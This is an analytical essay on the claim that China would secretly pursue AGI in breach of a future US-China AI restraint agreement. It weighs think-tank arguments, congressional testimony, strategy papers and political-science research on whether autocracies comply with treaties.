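# Claims That China Would Run Secret AGI Projects Under an International Agreement, and the Evidence for Them

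## What the claim says and what could count as evidence for it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and during 2026 a growing number of people inside the American companies asked for an international way to slow the technology down. A recurring objection in Washington is that China would cheat by signing an agreement to limit advanced AI and then continuing to build it in secret. Several American strategists and congressional witnesses hold some version of this view. Since no such agreement exists, they are making a forecast, and it is hard to tell what could count as evidence for or against it.

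Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. An inspector visiting a data center could not tell where either threshold lies, so an agreement would have to limit something more tangible, such as frontier development, which is work to build AI systems more capable than the best that exist. A restraint agreement is any deal, formal or informal, by which states limit or slow frontier development. Some proposals would do this by capping the compute (processing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers) that a developer may use to train a model. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

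A covert project is frontier development that a state runs or knowingly permits, and hides, in breach of a restraint agreement. This definition excludes several things that could be mistaken for a covert project. A Chinese company that smuggles American chips breaks US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, but the Chinese government never agreed to those rules. If a laboratory hides a training run from its own government, the state has not knowingly permitted it. Classified military AI work in 2026, whether Chinese or American, breaches no restraint agreement. A government that announces its withdrawal and openly resumes development has ended the agreement, which is also a real danger but has different warning signs.

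### Four separate statements

People who argue about Chinese cheating often run together four statements:

- China is racing toward AGI.
- China has a secret state AGI program now.
- China would run a secret program under a restraint agreement.
- A secret program under an agreement would go undetected.

The covert-project claim is only the statement about conduct under an agreement, and any of the other statements could be true without it. A country can race openly, through companies that publish their models. It can have a secret program today and close it on signing, if it gets enough in return. It can also cheat but be bad at hiding it. For an American negotiator, detection may matter more than intent, because a government can sign with a partner it distrusts if it would catch a violation in time to respond. But evidence that a project could stay hidden does not establish that anyone would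 start one.

The commonest slide is from racing to cheating, and the American companies themselves make a good test of it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta compete about as hard as companies can. Yet in July 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported, staff from all of them, senior executives included, jointly asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. Suppose someone had pointed to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that each would secretly break a pact to slow down. The inference would fail, because a company races when no pact binds its rivals, whether or not it would keep one. (The signatures do not prove that the companies *would* keep a pact, either. Signing a letter is cheap.)

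Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this point precise. Let C stand for "China would cheat" and R for "China is racing". Observing R multiplies the odds of C by P(R | C) / P(R | not C), the chance of seeing a race if China would cheat divided by the chance of seeing one if it would not. If nearly every capable state races while its rivals are free to, both chances are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the odds barely change. Racing is still some evidence for the claim, because a country with no interest in AGI and no frontier industry could hardly run a covert project. But I think it does little more than remove an easy reason for dismissing the claim.

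Game theorists distinguish two situations in which rivals without an agreement can end up racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a party that could hide its racing would cheat. In an assurance game, each side likes joint restraint best and races only for fear of holding back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the American companies in a prisoner's dilemma, which may be right. Players in either game want a binding agreement with checks, but those in a prisoner's dilemma would break an unchecked one. The covert-project claim is about whether a party would keep an agreement if it could cheat undetected, and neither a race nor a call for talks shows whether it would.

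### What the two governments have agreed to

China and the United States have never made a restraint agreement, so nobody can have observed China breaching one. The two countries have made several smaller arrangements, whose significance is easy to overstate.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle with no provision for verification. It covers only one use of AI and doesn't limit how capable either country's AI systems can be.

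The two governments had held one round of AI talks in Geneva earlier in 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Semafor, wanted the talks to produce "best practices" for keeping advanced models away from nonstate actors. Both governments share that interest, and pursuing it would not require either to limit its own AI development. Even so, Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only an "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

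Pressure for something stronger came from employees of the AI companies, who published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text with 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter is not binding and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, though OpenAI said the need would arise "at some point in the future". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later recommended that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification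 measures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly and set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and the plan came with no other commitments. Amodei also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed US legislation and rejected a pause outright, partly to keep authoritarian states from building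 powerful AI first. The best-known American slowdown plan therefore falls some way short of offering China a treaty.

Chinese officials rejected the proposal within days. The commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attributed that response to geopolitics and thought it might change. We might expect a government that planned to sign anything and cheat to respond more favourably. But this is weak evidence, because the proposal was a private citizen's essay and Beijing lost nothing by refusing it.

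Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, produced the most concrete results so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", planned the next exchange for November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the Chinese text with the White House version, which uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI". Trump prefers that name for artificial intelligence in general, so the "SI Dialogue" is not a negotiation over superintelligence in the usual sense.

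Neither text limits development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The incident channel could eventually provide some evidence of how candid China is, since Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. For now, a lack of warnings would be hard to interpret, because neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

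The US government has been no more willing to bind itself. On September 29, Trump announced a voluntary accord with American technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the same time, he dismissed calls for joint safety work with Beijing, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

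Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase sets no limit by itself. Trump said that they had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side has explained how that would work. Even on a generous reading, the promise covers only how militaries use AI, so a state could keep it fully and still build superintelligence.

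### What evidence could show

Since there is no breach to observe, direct evidence can concern only China's present programs, its stated intentions and its capacity to hide a project. Proof of a secret Chinese AGI program today should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of cheating, because it would show that the state has the organization and the inclination to work in secret. But the program might not survive an agreement that gave Beijing something it wanted, such as a matching halt in the United States. Stated intentions are most informative when officials did not mean outsiders to hear them. An internal order to prepare a hidden reserve of chips for use after signing would be nearly decisive, while a speech in favor of cooperation is compatible with either cheating or complying. Evidence of capacity, such as unrecorded chips or concealed data centers, helps show whether a covert project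 could work but is weak evidence of whether leaders would choose one.

The rest of the case is indirect, and each kind of evidence suits a different question. Arguments from the nature of the regime concern whether a one-party state would gain from cheating and whether anyone inside it could object. Historical precedent can show how often governments, including China's, have broken comparable agreements, and under what conditions. Intelligence findings, procurement records and budgets can help establish whether a secret program exists now. Cases of smuggling and other evasion of foreign controls show what Chinese firms and agencies can obtain and conceal, and sometimes what officials tolerate. China specialists can say whether Beijing's leaders want AGI badly enough to risk being caught. Technical studies of detection address how large a project could stay hidden, and for how long. A useful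 test for each kind of evidence is whether the same evidence about the United States would persuade the same people that Washington would cheat.

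## Who makes the claim, and in what words

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the strong form of the covert-project claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank in Virginia. They write that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI, in part because "Beijing intends to cheat". Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Many other people make weaker claims about China that listeners could easily mistake for this one.

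### "Beijing intends to cheat"

Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons for China's supposed preference. First, they argue, the legal system in the United States and allied countries enforces treaties at home, so Chinese leaders can expect American companies to more or less obey an AI agreement. In their account, those leaders also know that party members will make sure nobody obeys it in China, so the agreement would slow only the American side. Dodge and Hochberg see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet nuclear arms control.

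The second reason is that China is behind, especially in foundation models (the large general-purpose models that developers build products on) and in the hardware to run them. A country that is behind gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

That is a decent explanation of why China might sign, but China could benefit from some agreements without cheating. If an agreement capped training compute at the level American companies use now, they would have to stop increasing it, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached the cap. China would narrow the gap without breaking any rule, and its leaders wouldn't have to decide whether to cheat until they had caught up. If the agreement instead froze each country at its current level, China would have a reason to cheat from the first day, but also a reason not to sign. Being behind could therefore give China a reason to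 comply or a reason to cheat, depending on terms that Dodge and Hochberg don't discuss.

None of the article's 43 numbered footnotes supports the paragraph about cheating. The nearest evidence comes two pages earlier, where Dodge and Hochberg write that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to prevent enforcement against itself. They cite an article on the decline of the American telecom equipment industry. For the claim that Beijing tilts technological competition toward its own companies, they cite an essay on Hochberg's Substack. Later they cite a State Department report for Russian breaches of arms control agreements. This evidence might reasonably make a reader more suspicious of China, or of autocracies in general, but none of it concerns what Chinese leaders plan to do about an AI agreement.

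Dodge and Hochberg give no source for the word "intends," which implies that China's leaders have already decided to break an agreement that nobody has drafted. They infer this intention from incentives, reasoning that Beijing plans to cheat because it would benefit from cheating. The inference supports a weaker claim, that China would have a reason to cheat if it expected to get away with it.

It is also unclear whether they mean a covert project. They write about "cutting-edge" AI and do not single out AGI. They describe party members making sure that Chinese companies ignore the rules, which the companies could do openly and without developing frontier AI.

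The strength of the claim varies elsewhere in the article. At one point Dodge and Hochberg put the likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They did not calculate this figure. They say that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing it after a conversation with one of them, and that they edited the result. They published it under their own names, so the claim is theirs. In their conclusion they write only that China will take part in arms control to the extent that its leaders expect a comparative advantage. This is a much milder claim, since most governments sign treaties because they expect to benefit, and a government can benefit from a treaty that it keeps.

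The conclusion also states a general rule that states will undermine any framework that really restricts their ability to improve their standing. If this rule applies to all states, including the United States, the contrast between law-abiding Americans and cheating Chinese disappears. If American institutions make the United States an exception, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, the rule gives little support to the case against China, which has to rest on evidence about China.

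Their premise that China wants AI arms control is also weakly supported. Their evidence is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025. By their own description, it proposes cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. None of these would limit frontier development. When Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese ministries attacked the idea within days.

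### What witnesses told Congress

Three witnesses testified at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) hearing on June 25, 2025, and none of them said that China would cheat on an agreement. Speakers often expressed distrust of China, but the committee's two leaders were talking about theft and racing. The chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the party was "moving fast and not playing fair" and mentioned theft of intellectual property and chip smuggling. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

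Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, was the most pessimistic about agreements. When Representative Seth Moulton asked him what norms an international agreement on AI should contain, he answered that "we are so far from that at this point". His reason was uncertainty about how AI would develop, which would trouble negotiators even if they trusted each other completely. He also suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks of AI. In his written statement, Mahnken (2025) named two ways the United States could fail, neither of which involves anyone breaking a promise. It could hold itself back until China overtakes it, or it could carelessly let China take its innovations and data.

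Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wanted tighter export controls and more government testing of AI models. Clark (2025) wrote that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. At the hearing, he said Americans would learn of dangerous behavior in American models because the companies publish their safety research, but would not learn of it in Chinese models. This claim is more relevant to cheating, but it describes how little outsiders can see today, when China has no duty to show them anything. An agreement might or might not change that.

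Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States is in two races with China. One is for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other is toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". If very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, he said, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing, and "if we can figure out appropriate verification measures" there could be room to discuss guardrails on superintelligence. He also called China a hostile nation and complained that its military could buy, steal and download American technology, but he evidently thought a deal was possible if it could be verified.

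Moulton started from much the same premise as Dodge and Hochberg, saying that Americans were following norms on their own and that "the concern is China". But he concluded that the United States must somehow reach a "Geneva convention-like agreement" with at least a chance of limiting what its adversaries do with AI at the extremes. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi complained that most of the hearing assumed that winning was what mattered, and picked out this remark as deserving more notice. They disagree mostly about whether an imperfect agreement with an untrustworthy partner is worth having. Dodge and Hochberg think that it would bind only the United States, while Moulton thought that it might restrain China somewhat.

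Three testimonies from 2026 concern export controls and theft. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, gave the first, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, on January 14. The witness attacked the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, arguing that the chips would speed up China's military modernization and that Beijing would never let itself become dependent on American suppliers. The statement contains no claim about how China would behave under an agreement.

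On April 16, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute gave the Select Committee a longer list of Chinese misconduct. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) describes Chinese companies using distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another) to copy American systems, Chinese operatives stealing trade secrets, and the possibility that they would corrupt the data used to train American models. Mahmood came closest to describing a covert project when he considered nationalization. He noted that China's chips and researchers are spread across many organizations, and that the party could force them together to make up for its shortages. But he presented this as a future possibility, did not say that it would be secret, and did not mention an international agreement.

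Mahmood also asked Congress to request a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, on China's frontier AI. One of his reasons was that "the intentions of Chinese leadership are unclear". He had just written many pages about Chinese theft and sabotage, so he can hardly be called naive about Beijing. His request is hard to reconcile with the confidence of "Beijing intends to cheat".

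David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, spoke to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) urged Congress to pass bills against smuggling, remote access to American chips and the copying of American models. He worried about how authoritarian governments would use AI, above all to track and coerce individuals. Like the FDD witness, he did not say whether China would keep an agreement.

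All six witnesses spoke of theft, smuggling, racing or some mixture of these, and none predicted that China would cheat on an agreement to limit AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal came closer to the claim than any of them when he doubted that China is a trustworthy partner. The hearings were about competitiveness and export controls, so a witness who expected China to cheat would have had little occasion to mention it. Still, anyone who cites this testimony as expert support for the covert-project claim is inferring something the witnesses did not say.

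The testimony supports the factual premise of Dodge and Hochberg's second reason. Mahmood put China's frontier models about seven months behind America's, and Feith said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer. FDD's witness quoted Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to "face up to the gap". China's leaders seem to know that they are behind, which gives them an interest in slowing America down, but this doesn't show how they would behave afterward.

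### Strategy papers, a scenario and a remark about pausing

The idea that someone would secretly break an AI treaty predates all of these hearings. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", calls hopes for an international treaty on safety "fanciful". His argument is based on what he calls breakout, a dash by one party to get ahead before the others can respond, and has little to do with the character of the Chinese government.

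In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares two kinds of arms control. As an illustration, suppose a treaty leaves two countries with 5,000 nuclear warheads each, and one secretly builds 500 more. The cheater gains almost nothing, because its rival can still destroy it. If the treaty had taken both countries down to zero, the same 500 warheads would leave the other country unable to retaliate in kind. He thinks AI resembles the second case. If a lead of a few months on AGI would be decisive, a treaty-breaker could "gain a huge edge by secretly starting a crash program", and the temptation would be too great for any arrangement to last.

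This warning is conditional and names no country. The reasoning applies to Washington as much as to Beijing, and each would have to fear the other. The argument is strongest against a pause that begins when both sides are months away from superintelligence. If an agreement instead stopped both countries so far short of it that a crash program would take two or three years, the honest party would have time to notice and restart its own work, and cheating would look much less attractive.

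Aschenbrenner is more cautious in his claims about China than his title suggests. He writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", before listing reasons to fear the party, including the camps for Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong. He also favors an eventual deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. His objection is therefore to a treaty between near equals. He expects China to accept terms when it has no hope of winning, and he seems to trust American power more than Chinese good faith to ensure that it complies.

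In April 2025 two founders of Gladstone AI, which Beall also co-founded, wrote in a similar spirit but left more room for verification. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, believe that the United States must get well ahead of China and actively delay Chinese progress. In this argument for racing, they are sure that Beijing takes the technology seriously, and they cite its spending on AI infrastructure and restrictions on employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. On agreements, they write that in an ideal world chips would carry security features that allow "trustless enforcement of international agreements", meaning enforcement that works even if neither side believes the other. Such tools did not exist when they wrote, and they expected them to take years under normal conditions. They wanted any American superintelligence project to include work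 on them.

Harris and Harris add that better intelligence on Chinese AI could give the United States an option it now lacks, which is to not build superintelligence if it could not control the result. They treat Chinese secrecy as a problem that the United States could partly solve, whereas Dodge and Hochberg regard verification against an adversary as almost impossible.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence meant to work without relying on promises. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence could sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would keep every state from trying to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes.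 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

The covert-project claim matters to MAIM because a state can threaten only a project that it knows about. If China could hide one completely, deterrence would fail for the same reason that a treaty would. But MAIM does not require predicting that China in particular would cheat, since each side threatens the other and the threats would work with or without an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

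*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail how the next few years might go. In it, China gathers its AI research into one national effort and steals an American company's most advanced model. No restraint agreement is in force at the time, so the story depicts racing and theft, not cheating on an agreement. A scenario can show that a sequence of events is internally consistent and can prompt people to prepare for it, but, like a war game, it is not evidence that China would behave that way.

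Vice President J.D. Vance also said in a May 2025 interview that he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might not pause as well. This sounds like the covert-project claim, but China would not be breaking an agreement if it continued after the United States paused alone. Dodge and Hochberg quote a remark Vance made three months earlier at a summit in Paris, where he told delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. That remark does not predict that China would break an agreement either.

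The table sorts the main texts by what each claims about an agreement. It leaves out *AI 2027*, because it is a story, and the MAIM proposal, because it relies on threats that would apply with or without a treaty.

| Kind of statement | Who makes it | What they assert |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prediction | Dodge and Hochberg | Beijing "intends to cheat" |
| Conditional warning | Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | If a lead of months is decisive, the temptation to break a treaty secretly will be too great |
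| Call for verification | Beall, at the 2025 hearing | If verification is possible, there could be room to discuss guardrails on superintelligence |
| Call for verification | Harris and Harris | Tools that enforce agreements without trust do not exist yet and are worth building |
| No claim about Chinese conduct under an agreement | Mahnken, Clark, FDD, Mahmood, Feith | China is racing, stealing or smuggling, or would misuse powerful AI |

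### The charge that the race story serves companies

Some critics think lobbying did much to create the picture of China as a determined rival. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist at Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes this case in detail. It begins with Mark Zuckerberg telling senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and linked every request it made to beating China.

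One claim directly about a secret program came from Sam Altman, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the same phrase when it advised Congress to fund an American version.

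The critique is a good objection to treating a race as established fact. But companies use the race to argue for opposite policies, which doesn't fit a simple story in which they invented it for one purpose. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten export controls. Nvidia says the controls are misguided and that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, used the same race to argue for selling American chips to Chinese developers. The journalist accepts that some advocates are sincere.

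The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic. The article counts Coefficient Giving among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China, and the journalist discloses the funding. Dismissing a claim because of who funds the people making it would mean dismissing claims on both sides.

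The usual reply to the lobbying critique is correct: a company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China. But its motive can affect how much its statements count as evidence. If a firm would warn of a secret Chinese program whether or not one existed, because the warning helps it win contracts, then the warning is as weak a signal as the race itself, and the listener needs another source.

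The critique also targets the story of a race to AGI, and is only indirectly relevant to whether China would cheat. It cannot show what a Chinese government that did want AGI would do after signing an agreement.

Hochberg's background is in semiconductors, and his article with Dodge recommends promoting American and allied industry. It also recommends strict export controls, which reduce some chip companies' sales, so it isn't obvious which way his interests would push him. His interests hardly matter for most of the article, because anyone can examine the argument that American law would enforce an agreement and Chinese officials would not. But the sentence about Beijing's intentions has no source, so a reader who accepts it is relying on Dodge and Hochberg's judgment about what Chinese leaders have decided.

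## Reasoning from the nature of the regime

Dodge and Hochberg seem to infer Beijing's intentions partly from the kind of state China is. In a country without the rule of law, they write, "politics takes precedence" over keeping to controls, especially when the other party is a rival. Many people who distrust China reason this way without spelling it out. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

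1. A treaty binds American companies, because American courts enforce it.
2. The Communist Party stands above Chinese law, so no Chinese court would hold it to a treaty.
3. The Party can order laboratories to do forbidden work and keep quiet about it.
4. China's press, courts and whistleblowers are too weak to expose the work.
5. Therefore Beijing would cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg argue for the legal contrast and assert, without arguing for it, something close to the Party's power over laboratories. They don't state that China's means of exposing secrets are weak, but their argument needs this premise because the Party would gain little from ordering secrecy if its secrets always leaked.

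The premise about American companies holds only for some agreements. An American court can enforce a treaty against a company if the text applies directly as domestic law, or if Congress has passed a statute to carry it out. A court cannot enforce a statement by two presidents, and everything Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026 took that form. Under an informal restraint agreement, American companies would be legally free to continue the restricted work, and the contrast with China would be much smaller than Dodge and Hochberg suggest.

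The premises about China are better supported. Party committees supervise the courts, even though the constitution says that no organization is above the law, and since 2018 the constitution's first article has made Party leadership the defining feature of the political system. A Chinese court is therefore unlikely to order the Politburo to honor a treaty. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets, and Party committees sit inside universities and technology companies. An engineer with proof of a forbidden training run would struggle to find a Chinese newspaper willing to publish it.

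But all of this describes what China's leaders could do. It shows what they would do only if leaders cheat whenever they can, which is not one of the four premises. The argument is missing a premise about payoffs. Suppose the leadership would gain G from a secret project that stayed hidden and lose L if it were exposed, and p is the chance of exposure. The expected gain from cheating is positive only if (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). A calculating leader would therefore cheat if the chance of exposure was below one half when the gain and loss were equal, but only if it was below one in ten when the loss was nine times the gain.

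Weak courts and a controlled press lower the chance that cheating would be detected (p). The nature of the regime therefore bears on intent indirectly, by making cheating less risky. It doesn't determine p on its own, because foreign intelligence agencies don't rely on the Chinese press. It is also very weak evidence about the gain from cheating (G) and the loss if caught (L), which depend on how badly China's leaders want AGI, whether they fear losing control of it, and how the United States would respond to a breach.

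### Whether democracies keep their agreements better

If autocracies broke their agreements far more often than democracies, an analyst could use that record to judge whether a particular government was likely to break one, without knowing its motives. Political scientists have looked for such a difference since at least the 1990s, mostly outside arms control, and their findings are patchy.

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, examined the old worry that democracies make poor partners because voters change their minds. He found that military alliances between democracies outlived both alliances between nondemocracies and mixed ones. This is some evidence that democracies are reliable, but an alliance can also last because both members still want it, which doesn't test whether they would keep an unwelcome promise. *Why Democracies May Actually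 Be Less Reliable Allies* uses a tougher test, whether allies actually intervened when the time came. It argues that changes of government and pressure from organized interests can make democracies less dependable. One example is an American president abandoning a predecessor's agreement, although this mechanism leads more naturally to open withdrawal than to secret cheating.

*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) uses a game-theoretic model to study cooperation between pairs of countries. In the model, domestic institutions affect how credibly leaders can commit themselves, how well they can bear the consequences of a failed policy, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. The model predicted that two democracies, or two autocracies, would cooperate more readily than one of each, and a large dataset of recorded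 events between states was consistent with this prediction. The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the result is discouraging for anyone who wants an agreement. But it gives little support to the claim that China would run a covert project, because Leeds measured how readily states cooperate, not whether they cheat. Also, if autocracies simply could not commit themselves, pairs of autocracies should cooperate least of all.

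The best support for the regime argument comes from monetary law. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied compliance with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which bars countries that accept it from restricting payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members of the Fund can choose whether to accept the article, but acceptance is permanent. Simmons found that governments with a reputation for respecting the rule of law at home were more likely to comply. She reasons that these governments have a valuable reputation to protect, while those that regularly ignore property rights have little to lose.

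This is close to what Dodge and Hochberg believe, and it counts in their favor. But the mechanism may not carry over. In Simmons's account, investors and traders enforce the rules, because they can see currency restrictions and take their business elsewhere. They couldn't react to a training run they didn't know about. She also found that governments comply when other countries in their region do, partly because the consequences of breaking a rule are milder when everyone else is breaking it. If anything similar applied to a two-country AI agreement, China's conduct would depend partly on America's.

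Other researchers question whether "autocracy" is a useful category. Political scientists call the punishment a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down "audience costs." A leader who faces such costs can threaten more credibly, and scholars long assumed that only voters could impose them. But in a party-run state, senior officials can also remove a leader, as Soviet officials did with Khrushchev in 1964. Estimates from military disputes between 1946 and 1999 fit this idea. The chance that a country would resist a threat militarily was about 27 percent when the threat came from a stable democracy, and about the same when it came from a single-party regime. It was about 48 percent when the threat came from a personalist dictatorship, where the leader controls the security services and high office depends on his favor.

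That result should make people more careful about treating all autocracies alike, but it has limited relevance to a covert project because audience costs arise from a *visible* retreat. If the breach were secret, the officials who could punish the leader would either not know about it or be taking part. The Politburo might also approve of a hidden data center, even if it would remove its general secretary for humiliation over Taiwan.

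*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) applied the same distinction to treaties. Most kinds of autocracy differed little or not at all from democracies in how readily they signed treaties and how well they complied. The exception was "bossism", Chyzh's term for a party-based regime that one person dominates. These regimes were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them, which is the pattern to expect if the covert-project claim is right.

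Chyzh's finding is moderate evidence for the claim if Xi's China is a boss regime, and evidence against it if the Party still constrains him. Xi had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018, took a third term as Party leader in 2022 and has purged many senior generals, all of which points toward personal rule. But the Party remains a large organization with its own rules for promotion, and it had a more collective leadership for decades before him. Chyzh also found that every type of regime, including democracies, was more likely to sign and less likely to comply when the other party was a boss. If China is a boss regime, the model therefore predicts that the United States would be less likely to comply too.

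There is little research on arms control in particular. A 2018 report from the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that later published Dodge and Hochberg, observes that few studies explain why countries or leaders choose not to comply. Its case studies include Iraq and North Korea. Such cases can help explain why violators cheat but can't show how common cheating is among autocracies, since researchers study those two countries largely because they cheated. Tobias Risse has made what the Peace Research Center Prague calls the first global quantitative study of liberal democracy and support for arms control. He finds that democracies back limits on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but back nuclear limits only when democracies lead the effort. His study covers support for agreements rather than compliance, and a government can break an agreement it supports.

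The most direct test of whether autocracies are less likely to comply with international rules has not yet been run. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev say that nobody has investigated the question systematically. They plan to show hypothetical treaties to 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, varying the subject, the means of enforcement and how many other democracies and autocracies comply. They expect officials in democracies to favor compliance more overall, with a smaller gap on technical subjects and on agreements that respect state autonomy. The gap for an AI agreement might be large or small, depending on how its drafters present it. The experiment will also measure only what officials prefer, while in China a handful of people at the top would decide whether to start a covert project.

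### Why compliance rates mislead

Even a complete record of which states kept which treaties would be hard to interpret, because states choose what to sign. A landlocked country, for example, could easily comply with a treaty limiting battleships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

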